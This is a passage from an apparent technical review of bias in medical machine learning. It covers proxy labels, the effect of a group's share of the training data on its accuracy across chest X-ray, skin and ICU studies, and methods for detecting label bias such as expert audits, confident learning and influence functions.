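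The objection is stronger when developers choose the model's inputs. An additional feature cannot make the best possible prediction worse if the label is perfect and there is enough data, but it can if the label is a proxy. Suppose average yearly costs depend on both illness and access to care, and half the patients at each level of illness have good access.

| | Good access | Poor access | Average |
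|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | $10,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Mild illness | $7,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

A model given only the severity of patients' illness predicts costs of $8,000 for severe illness and $5,000 for mild illness, so it ranks every severely ill patient above every mildly ill one. A model also given patients' access to care predicts costs more accurately, but it ranks mildly ill patients with good access above severely ill patients with poor access, and its AUROC for severe illness is 0.75 instead of 1. Developers who have to use a proxy should therefore be wary of features that mainly predict the proxy's errors, such as distance from a hospital or the number of past specialist visits.

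Choosing a target also means deciding what the model is for. In the label experiment, the patients selected by predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by predicted cost. A health system that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients would therefore be less well served by predicted illness. But the manufacturer's index kept predicted cost as one component and still removed most of the measured bias, so a health system may not have to choose between finding expensive patients and reducing bias.

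## Does a larger share of the training data raise a group's accuracy?

Balanced training and targeted data collection both depend on the assumption that a model becomes more accurate for a group as the group's share of the training data grows. Direct tests of this assumption have produced conflicting results. For some groups, accuracy rises a lot with a larger share. For others, it is just as high when the training data contain none of their members, and for some it falls when developers add more of their data.

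### Gaps that do not follow group size

Early doubts that a larger share helps came from work on large chest X-ray collections. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the Boston, Stanford and National Institutes of Health images, separately and combined. They compared the groups' true positive rates for each disease and checked whether the networks did better for a group on diseases where it made up a larger share of the patients with the disease.

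They calculated this correlation for 33 combinations of group and dataset. Most of the correlations were positive, but only six were significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. In the National Institutes of Health images, for example, women made up 45% of the patients with each of three conditions, but their true positive rate was 15.5 points below men's for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), 7.9 points below for nodules and 4.7 points above for a collapsed lung.

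This is weaker evidence against the assumption than it may seem. Each correlation drew on at most 14 diagnostic labels, so it had to exceed about 0.76 to count as significant. All the labels in a collection also describe the same images, so a group's share of the patients varied from disease to disease, but its share of the whole training set stayed fixed. At a shared threshold, a group in which a disease is common can have a higher true positive rate even if the model is no better at recognising the disease in that group.

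Results from the combined dataset suggest more clearly that something other than a group's share of the data matters. The average gap between the sexes was 4.5 points for the network trained on all three collections, and between 6.2 and 19.0 points for the other networks. Women made up 45% of the combined images, about the same as in the separate collections. However, the combined network covered only the eight labels that all three collections had in common.

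In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, using one X-ray per patient and ten random splits of the data. For a collapsed lung, AUROC in the National Institutes of Health images was higher for men at all three shares, even when the network had trained only on women. In the Stanford images, it was higher for women at all three shares.

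The researchers then trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap between the sexes appeared only in tests on the National Institutes of Health images, regardless of which collection was used for training. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of each X-ray to remove the breasts did not close the gap. The cause seems to lie in the images or labels of the National Institutes of Health collection, but the researchers could not identify it.

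Weng and colleagues still found that each sex's share of the training data affected its AUROC, strongly for some diseases. A group's accuracy can therefore rise with its share even if the gap between groups never closes.

### Eleven mixtures of the same size

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, studied how a group's share of the training data affects its accuracy. They trained a starting model on a random part of a dataset, then continued training it on further examples (fine-tuning). For each attribute, they prepared 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They fine-tuned nine models on each set and fitted a straight line relating each group's accuracy to its share.

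They did this with Boston chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs or not), photographs of skin lesions (malignant or benign), online comments (toxic or not) and coloured handwritten digits (even or odd). They divided the examples by sex, age and race, and by technical attributes such as the angle of the X-ray. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

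The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. At a slope of 0.14, a group's accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as its share of the data goes from 0% to 100%. The table shows some of the results from fine-tuning the whole network, averaged over the two groups in each pair. To check for random variation, the researchers also split each dataset into two arbitrary groups.

| Data | How the groups were divided | Change in accuracy from 0% to 100% (points) |
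|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| | Under or over 60 | 0.9 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| | At random | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| | Part of the body | 8.2 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Under or over 50 | 4.9 |
| | At random | −1.0 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| | Mention of race | 3.7 |
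| | At random | 0.8 |

On chest X-rays, models did about as well on a group defined by sex or race when the fine-tuning data contained no one from that group as when it contained only that group. On skin lesions, the group's share of the data made a difference of about five points, both for sex and for age. Dataset size may partly explain why the results differed, since there were only 3,184 skin images for fine-tuning, compared with 22,353 X-rays, and a separate test on X-rays found slightly larger effects with less data.

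### Three explanations that fell short

Alloula and colleagues tested three common beliefs about which groups benefit from a larger share: those that were rare in the starting model's training data, those for which that model was inaccurate, and those in which one label is much more common than the other. None of these beliefs held consistently across the datasets. For example, patients with support devices such as tubes and pacemakers made up only about a fifth of the X-ray data, but changing their share made no difference to accuracy when the researchers retrained only the network's last layer.

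The results for the separate datasets give more support to one of these beliefs. Groups with lower initial accuracy gained more in the X-rays (a correlation of 0.52) and in the comments (0.93), and only the skin lesions showed no such relationship. Label imbalance predicted the benefit only in the comments, and rarity did not predict it significantly in any dataset. Giving more data to the group with the lowest accuracy is therefore an unreliable rule, but these experiments do not show that it is useless.

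### Separation inside the model

Alloula and colleagues propose latent separation as the explanation. Before a network makes its prediction, it converts each image into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in their X-ray model. If images of ill women and ill men produce similar numbers, and those of healthy women and healthy men do too, the last step of the prediction can work the same way for both sexes, and the model can learn to classify women's images from examples of men. If the numbers differ between the sexes, the model needs examples of both.

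They measured the difference with the total variation distance, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over a set of ranges $b$ is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b |p(b)-q(b)|.$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose one of the numbers is low for 50% of ill women and 40% of ill men, medium for 30% and 35%, and high for 20% and 25%. The distance is then (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. If a model used only this number to decide whom to flag, the shares of ill women and ill men it flagged could differ by at most 10 percentage points.

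This leads to a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Suppose that the total variation distance between the two groups is at most $\varepsilon$, both among ill patients and among healthy ones. Any classifier that uses these numbers then flags a share of ill women within $\varepsilon$ of its share for all ill patients, and the same is true of healthy women. Its balanced accuracy for women is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of its balanced accuracy for everyone. Now take two classifiers trained on different mixtures of women and men. Each can differ from its own overall accuracy by up to $\varepsilon$, so

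$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_{g} - \mathrm{Acc}''_{g}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\mathrm{Acc}' - \mathrm{Acc}''|,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}'_g$ and $\mathrm{Acc}''_g$ are the two classifiers' accuracies for group $g$.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes from 0.800 to 0.802, accuracy for women can change by at most 0.062, however many women the training data contain. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, the limit is 0.502, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem shows that accuracy cannot be very sensitive to a group's share of the training data when the groups lie close together, but it does not show whether accuracy is sensitive when they lie far apart.

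It also assumes that training changes only the final classifier, not the internal numbers. The researchers found that the separation stayed roughly constant even when they retrained the whole network.

The theorem requires the distance for all of the numbers together, but the reported distances are averages of the distances for each number separately. Suppose that a model uses two numbers, each of which is high for half the patients in both groups. In one group the two are always high together or low together, and in the other group one is always high when the other is low. Each number has a distance of 0 on its own, but the two together distinguish the groups perfectly, so their joint distance is 1. The reported averages are useful for comparing attributes, but they do not guarantee that a group's accuracy will stay within the limit.

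Small samples are another problem because they inflate the estimated distance. In the skin images, where the smallest group had 60 examples, even the random groups had a distance above 0.25.

### How well separation predicted the benefit

The cleanest test used the digits, which the researchers coloured red or green at random before training a model to tell even from odd. Colour is irrelevant to that task, but the model has to recognise each digit. The separation between digits below five and the rest was 0.17, about twice that between red and green digits. As the theory predicts, the model did well on a colour missing from the fine-tuning data and badly on a missing set of digits. The colour groups and digit groups were equally common and had the same balance of even and odd, and the model was equally accurate on them at the start, so none of the three rival explanations would have predicted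 the difference.

In the other datasets, separation was also correlated with the effect of a group's share. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. Each correlation is calculated from few points. The skin images have only five, so their correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Much of the pattern also comes from technical attributes, such as whether an image shows the chest from the front or the side. These views look very different, so a model needs training on both. The differences between demographic groups were usually much smaller, and so were the effects of their share of the data.

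To test whether separation causes the sensitivity to a group's share, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty that brought the X-ray groups closer together inside the model. The separation fell by about 13%, and the average effect of a group's share fell from 1.0 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The model may have become insensitive because it lost some of the features that extra examples help it use.

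The most practical test used two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which are general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Both had trained on more than a million images. In both, groups defined by technical attributes, such as view or procedure, were the furthest apart, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers correctly predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data would matter most for the technical attributes. Balancing by view or procedure raised the groups' accuracy by about two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

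Alloula and colleagues note several limits to these findings. Comparing white with non-white patients may hide differences among the many groups in the second category. The effects are often modest. Developers can use the method to judge whether a group's share is likely to matter, but not to choose the share. Every experiment kept the total number of examples fixed, so none tested what happens when a developer adds patients from one group without removing others. The researchers also warn that their results could be used as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups.

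### Adding patients from other hospitals

Developers who need data from more patients often have to get it from another hospital, where the patients, equipment and records may all be different. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied the effect of adding such data to models that predict death in intensive care. They used the 12 American hospitals with more than 2,000 admissions each in eICU, a public database. Adding data from one of them, hospital 443, raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

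To predict which data would help, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The better the classifier did, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was −0.30, so the measure accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in the hospitals' mix of age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with performance. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

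Adding data from similar hospitals did not reliably raise accuracy for the worst-served group. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three most similar hospitals to hospital 443's training data, accuracy for that group rose from 58% to 83%, but the same procedure at hospital 199 lowered it from 75% to 50%. They attribute the fall to small samples.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied racial groups in more detail at the same 12 hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested it on 400 others from that hospital. Then they added 1,000 more patients to the training data, either from the same hospital or from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each group. In other experiments, they added patients from only one racial group.

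With logistic regression, three plausible rules failed to predict which hospital's data would help a group: choosing the hospital where the group made up the largest share of patients, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients from the group were most similar to those at the target hospital. The rules also failed with a model based on decision trees, and when the researchers measured AUROC instead of accuracy. With a neural network, all three worked for Black patients, but not for the other groups.

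The choice of hospital still seemed to matter a good deal. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the best, median and worst additions. "Recalibrated" means the researchers then adjusted the predicted risks using 200 held-out patients.

| | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black patients, recalibrated | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
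| White patients | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White patients, recalibrated | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Other patients | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other patients, recalibrated | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing the right data matters more than recalibration and that combining the two usually works best. The combination gave the best results for white patients and for the "other" group. But with the worst additions of hospital data, recalibration made results even worse for everyone except white patients, so it does not protect a minority group from a bad choice of hospital.

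Chance may explain part of the spread between the best and worst results. Only 42 of the 2,529 patients at hospital 199 are Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients, and a single changed prediction would move their accuracy by about 14 points. Even if none of the 12 additions had any effect, random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points would make the best appear to raise accuracy by about four points and the worst appear to lower it by about four. This noise also makes the results harder to predict, even with a rule that works.

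The researchers repeated the study in records from a Boston hospital, treating elective, urgent and emergency admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions raised the share of Black patients in the training data, but accuracy for Black patients fell by 4.2 points. The urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so this drop too could easily be due to chance.

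### The mean-discrepancy rule

Tan and colleagues propose a different rule, in which a developer adds the data source that most reduces a group's mean discrepancy. They define this as the difference between the share of the group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome.

A model with a large discrepancy cannot be accurate. If $FP$ is the number of patients wrongly flagged, $FN$ the number wrongly missed and $N$ the size of the group, then

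$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{|FP-FN|}{N} \le \frac{FP+FN}{N} = 1-\text{accuracy}.$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 patients die. A model flags 16 patients, including seven of the 10 who die, so it makes nine false alarms and misses three deaths. The discrepancy is 0.06 and the accuracy is 0.88, below the ceiling of 0.94.

In the hospital data, additions that reduced a minority group's discrepancy also tended to raise its accuracy. This is less informative than it sounds, because the discrepancy is itself part of the error:

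$$1-\text{accuracy} = \text{discrepancy} + \frac{2\min(FP,FN)}{N}.$$

If the second term stays the same, accuracy by definition rises one point for each point the discrepancy falls. The two are therefore likely to be correlated whatever data the developer adds. The rule can also favour a bad model. A model that flagged 10 patients in the example, none of whom died, would have no discrepancy and an accuracy of 0.80.

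Another, easier way to reduce the discrepancy is to move the group's threshold until the model flags the right number of people. The recalibration experiment doesn't show whether better data would still be needed after that, because its 200 patients came from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, not specifically from the group at the target hospital.

To apply the rule as Tan and colleagues state it, a developer has to train a model on each candidate source and test it on patients from the target group whose outcomes are known. The developer could instead use those patients to compare the models' accuracy directly. The discrepancy may still have one advantage, because calculating it requires only the group's overall outcome rate, not each patient's outcome. This could be useful where a disease registry supplies the rate, but Tan and colleagues did not test the rule this way.

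### Why some studies find a benefit and others do not

Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish a group's own accuracy from the gap between groups. *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation* (2022) tested networks that outline brain regions in scans. For white women, a network trained only on men did significantly worse than one trained only on women in 53 of 78 regions. Yet in most regions, the networks did better on men than on women even when trained only on women. More data from women would have improved accuracy for women without removing the gap.

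Within one dataset, the training mix can strongly affect one accuracy gap and barely affect another. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) varied the mix of sexes and ages in a collection of skin images. Accuracy differences between the sexes came mainly from the training mix and were largest when men supplied nearly all of the images. Differences between age groups hardly depended on the mix, and accuracy was highest for younger patients even when most of the training images came from older ones. The researchers ran no significance tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

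In studies that measure a group's own accuracy, the effect of enlarging its share depends first on whether the model can learn the same things from other patients. *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on heart scans from 176 people at a time to outline the heart's chambers and muscle, and scored the overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. Changing the proportion of women made no significant difference to the scores for either sex, but changing the proportion of Black people did make a significant difference, as the table shows.

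| Black people in the training data | Score for Black people | Score for white people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 |

One would expect this result if the network represented men's and women's hearts similarly but Black and white people's hearts differently, though nobody measured how far apart the groups' representations were in this case. The researchers also caution that an unmeasured factor associated with race could explain the result.

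The table also shows that the benefit shrinks quickly. The first quarter of the data raised the score for Black people by 0.032, and the remaining three-quarters added only 0.014. Alloula and colleagues similarly found effects about twice as large when a group's share was near 0% or 100% as across the whole range. A study that compares having no data from a group with having some is therefore much more likely to find a benefit than one that compares a 40% share with a 50% share, and both findings may be right. In Larrazabal and colleagues' chest X-ray results, the benefit also levelled off, at a share of half.

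The effect of a group's share also depends on what the model has already learned. Larrazabal and colleagues found that women's share of chest X-rays affected accuracy for women, but Alloula and colleagues found almost no such effect. In the first study, a network trained on men had learned from no X-rays of women. In the second, the starting model had already learned from 33,237 X-rays of both sexes, so leaving women out of the fine-tuning data removed much less information about them. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects of a group's share were up to ten times as large as when they retrained only the last layer. The two studies' results may also differ because the second covered only one condition, and Weng and colleagues' results suggest that the importance of the training mix varies by disease.

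The effect of a group's share of the training data can depend on the type of model, even when the data are the same. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease. The proportion of women in the training data did not significantly affect the performance of a logistic regression. A neural network was more sensitive to the proportion and also less accurate.

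The best mix may be hard to identify with very few examples. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned foundation models on X-rays from younger patients, older patients or a mixture. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model ranks ill patients ahead of healthy ones. When they raised the number of X-rays showing an enlarged heart from 100 to 500, a model designed for chest X-rays shifted towards doing better with younger patients' images, while a general-purpose model shifted towards doing better with older patients' images.

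With 100 training examples, the chest X-ray model did better when trained on either age group alone than on a mixture of the two. This is hard to explain, and a lucky or unlucky training run is a plausible cause. The researchers acknowledge that their confidence intervals reflect variation between test patients but not between training runs.

Tan and colleagues' results differ from the learning curves of Chen and colleagues and of Rolf and colleagues, probably mostly because of where the new patients came from. Those curves apply when a developer draws more patients from the same population. Tan and colleagues mostly added patients from other hospitals, who may differ from the target hospital's patients in their illnesses, treatment and records as well as their race. Adding another 1,000 patients from the same hospital generally raised accuracy, although some groups did worse and another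 hospital's data often helped more.

Even adding data from the hospital where a model will be used can lower a group's accuracy. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding a second hospital's chest X-rays to the training set lowered accuracy for the worst-served group at that hospital in 43% of cases. One explanation is that combining hospitals can create a new shortcut. If one hospital has sicker patients, a model can use signs of which hospital an X-ray came from as a clue to disease.

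A group's share of the training data is therefore a poor measure of how much the model still has to learn about that group. Even where the share makes no difference, developers need patients from the group for testing. Hospital 199's test set had seven Black patients, too few to show whether any of the 12 additions had helped them.

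## Can label bias be detected, and what does it do to the other remedies?

Test data from a patient group is useful only if the labels are right. To check the labels, developers can pay experts to relabel a sample, compare predictions with a separately recorded outcome, or look for suspicious patterns in the labels. Cheaper methods depend more on assumptions.

### Reading a sample of reports again

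Zhang and colleagues audited the labels of the Boston chest X-rays. A radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the labelling software had marked "no finding", about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnic group. The label was correct for 64.1% of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or their combination. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

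The models also performed worst in older patients, so label errors may explain part of that gap. But older patients tend to have several illnesses at once, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to classify.

The age difference could also come from the choice of reports. All 1,200 were labelled "no finding", so the audit measured how often that label is correct, which depends on how common illness is in the group as well as on the software. Suppose the software has the same error rates in both age groups, giving the label to 20% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. If 500 of 1,000 younger patients are ill, 100 ill and 450 healthy patients get the label, so it is correct 82% of the time. If 800 of 1,000 older patients are ill, 160 ill and 180 healthy patients get the label, so it is correct only 53% of the time.

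Auditing only "no finding" labels also misses every healthy patient whom the software labelled as ill. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on AI-generated labels for job advertisements, recommends sampling both label values in every subgroup. It also recommends hiding the outcome from the person checking the labels. A radiologist who knows that a patient died may be more likely to see disease.

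The radiologist in the Boston audit read the reports without the X-rays, so the audit can reveal where the software mislabeled a report but not where the original radiologist misread the image. If radiologists had overlooked more disease in one group, their reports would omit it, and the software's labels would match the reports.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) suggests how much labels from X-rays and labels from their reports can differ. Readers of 650 X-rays recorded fluid around the lungs in 136, after settling their disagreements. Two people who read the reports instead recorded it in 92 and 93. Only about a third of the reports received any label for fluid, presumably because the rest did not mention it. Some of these omissions may have been deliberate, for example if the fluid was already known or unimportant. According to *Limitations of Public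 Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most labelling software assigns labels to a whole report, so an image can carry the label of a disease that it does not show.

Language models can greatly reduce the work of rereading reports. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,446 chest CT reports. The new labels agreed with the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed 97 general disagreements and agreed with the language model in 72. Reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses any that both sets of labels share, including everything the original radiologist overlooked. Developers who want to compare error rates between groups also need a random sample, because disagreements are not typical cases.

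### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the labels are right for a share $p_1$ of one group and $p_2$ of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

relabelled cases in each group. If the labels are right 64% of the time in one group and 54% in the other, $n$ is about 376.

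| Label accuracy in the better group | Cases per group to detect a 10-point difference | Cases per group to detect a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 138 | 432 |
| 90% | 197 | 683 |
| 80% | 291 | 1,091 |
| 64% | 376 | 1,483 |

By this standard, the Boston audit was large enough to detect a 10-point difference between the sexes (about 600 reports each) or between two ethnic groups (about 400 each). It had only 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity, which gave it about a 53% chance of detecting a difference of that size between, for example, Black women and white men. Comparing all 15 pairs of combinations, with a strict correction for the number of tests, would require about 680 reports per combination.

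These numbers apply to each label value separately, so an audit of both values in two groups would need about 1,500 cases at the Boston level of accuracy. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) estimates that labelling a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, which would bring the total to between 50 and 376 hours. The same paper develops audits that combine a small labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one to make better use of each expert label.

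Another way to save time is to start with a small pilot and then relabel more cases where errors would matter most. But a pilot can miss the errors in a group, and an auditor who then assumed the group's error rate was zero would include no one from it in the second round. *Who Is the Regression About?* handles this with the "rule of three", by which $n$ correct labels in a row are still compatible with an error rate of up to about $3/n$. After 50 correct labels, for example, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

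### Comparing predictions with deaths and length of stay

If relabelling is too expensive, developers can compare the model's predictions with an outcome that does not depend on the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared cost predictions with patients' health. Zhang and colleagues linked the Boston X-rays to hospital records and compared the predicted probability of "no finding" with three outcomes: surviving the hospital stay, staying no more than 10 days in total, and leaving within 7 days of the X-ray.

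Calibration against the original labels did not differ significantly between groups. But among patients with the same predicted probability, those in the "other" ethnic category were more likely to die and to have long stays. Length of stay also differed considerably between age groups.

To interpret such differences as label bias, one has to assume that patients who are equally likely to have a clear X-ray have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group:

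$$P(Z=1 \mid q, g) = P(Z=1 \mid q).$$

Here $Z$ is the outcome, $q$ is the true probability that the X-ray shows no finding, and $g$ is the group. The assumption is hard to believe for age. If 1% of 30-year-olds and 6% of 85-year-olds with clear X-rays die in hospital from other causes, even perfect labels would fail the test. Relying on the assumption can also hide a problem, because a group that is otherwise healthier may have few deaths even if doctors miss much of its lung disease. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the age differences come from the labels or from differences in care.

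Several outcomes with different weaknesses give better evidence than one, and looking at smaller groups also helps. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) converted a commercial cost score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient had. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the observed average of 1.36, but they were wrong in every patient group that an algorithm had picked out for closer inspection. A model trained on costs was wrong in the same groups, while one trained on the number of conditions was accurate to within 0.25 conditions in all of them.

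### Searching for errors without correct labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding patients whose recorded label disagrees with a model's confident prediction. The method requires only the recorded labels and a model.

1. Divide the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. This way, the model never sees the label it is predicting.
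2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the model gives to it among patients who have it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Find patients for whom the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels qualify, choose the most probable one. If it differs from the recorded label, the recorded label is suspect.
4. Scale up the counts of suspect labels to estimate how common each kind of error is, then remove the suspect cases or send them to an expert.

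In symbols, with $X_j$ for the set of patients whose recorded label is $j$, the threshold is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x).$$

Suppose that 30 of 100 patients are ill and doctors miss 10 of them at random. If the features clearly separate ill patients from healthy ones, the model gives every healthy patient a risk of 0 and every ill patient a risk of 0.67, because two-thirds of the ill patients have a recorded diagnosis. The threshold for "ill" is then 0.67, and the method finds all 10 missed patients because they reach it.

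Now suppose the features don't predict who is ill. The model gives everyone the recorded risk of 0.20, so the thresholds are 0.20 for "ill" and 0.80 for "healthy". All 100 patients meet both thresholds, and the method assigns them the more probable label, "healthy". It therefore flags the 20 correct diagnoses as errors and finds none of the 10 missed diagnoses. Confident learning is much better suited to diseases that are clearly visible on an image than to outcomes that depend heavily on chance.

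Northcutt and colleagues also assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Label bias breaks this assumption, since ill patients in one group are more likely to be mislabelled than ill patients in another. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky therefore apply the method to each group separately in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023). They found biased labels in artificial data and in a hate speech dataset, but did not test the method on clinical data.

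Influence functions offer another way to search, but they require test patients with trustworthy labels. For a training patient $j$ and a test patient $k$ whom the model got wrong, they estimate how the loss $L_k$ would change if patient $j$ had slightly more weight $\epsilon_j$ in training:

$$\frac{dL_k}{d\epsilon_j} \approx -\nabla L_k^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_j,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of a patient's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A large positive value means that patient $j$ helped to cause the mistake, perhaps because of a wrong label.

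In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the nines in a set of handwritten fours and nines. Their method caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. It worked much less well on the Stanford chest X-rays, where they mislabelled a fifth of the patients with fluid around the lungs. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten training images ranked as most harmful had wrong labels. They had to simplify the calculation for the larger network used on the X-rays, which may have made it less reliable.

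### When every label is wrong in the same way

Doctors may miss disease in a consistent pattern rather than at random, and a model can learn that pattern. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested what confident learning can detect when label errors follow such a pattern. In segmentation, the label is an outline, so every pixel is labelled as inside or outside it. Their audit estimates, for each group, how many pixels are mislabelled and whether the outlines are too large or too small.

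They used photographs of faces and shrank the outlines of some or all of the women. Shrinking half of the women's outlines raised the estimated error rate for women from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. The audit also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small. The table shows what happened as the share of shrunken outlines rose further. The last column compares the model's predictions with the correct outlines, which a developer would not normally have.

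| Women's outlines made too small | Estimated label error, both sexes (%) | Error against the correct outlines, women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 75% | 6.2 | 15.4 |
| All | 3.1 | 18.4 |

With a moderate amount of bias, the model still learned to draw mostly correct outlines, so its predictions differed from the wrong labels. When all of the women's outlines were wrong, it learned to draw them too small. Its predictions then matched the labels, and the estimated error rate was almost as low as with correct labels. A low estimated error rate can therefore mean either that the labels are correct or that they are consistently wrong.

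Subtler bias was also harder to detect. In microscope images of cells, outlines that were about 4% too large barely changed the estimates. In photographs of skin lesions, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers introduced any bias. The gap could reflect worse outlines or lesions that are harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues therefore describe the estimates as indicators of possible bias and recommend that an expert check which group has the better labels.

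### How errors in one group spread to others

How much harm biased labels do, and to whom, depends partly on whether the model can distinguish the groups. Suppose a quarter of the ill patients in group B are labelled "healthy", and group A is the same size and has correct labels. A model that can distinguish the groups learns three-quarters of the true risk for group B. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses patients in group B whose true risk is between 0.5 and 0.67. A model that cannot distinguish them learns 87.5% of the true risk for everyone, and misses patients in both groups whose true risk is between 0.5 and 0.57. The damage is smaller, but comparing the groups would not reveal it.

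Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested the effect of label bias by mislabelling a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, across 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute. A network could recognise sex almost perfectly from chest X-rays, with an AUROC of up to 0.99, but much less well from retinal images, with an AUROC of 0.64. Where this AUROC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Where the groups were easier to recognise, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy and the other group was mostly unharmed.

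Group size matters too. For *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), Stanley, Mehta and colleagues trained networks to classify breast tissue on mammograms as dense or not dense. Radiologists grade density from A to D, and the researchers counted C and D as dense. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could recognise perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the grade C patients as not dense.

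They then set the threshold so that 10% of non-dense images would be false positives in a validation set with either correct labels or labels with the same bias as the training data. They always measured the final results against correct labels. The table shows the true positive rate of the group with the wrong labels.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Threshold set on correct labels | Threshold set on biased labels |
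|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| A random third of images | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

When the largest group had the wrong labels, the network could still separate dense from non-dense images well, and most of the harm came from the threshold. Dense images that are labelled non-dense in the validation set still get high scores, so each one above the threshold is wrongly counted as a false positive. The threshold then has to rise to keep the apparent false-positive rate at 10%.

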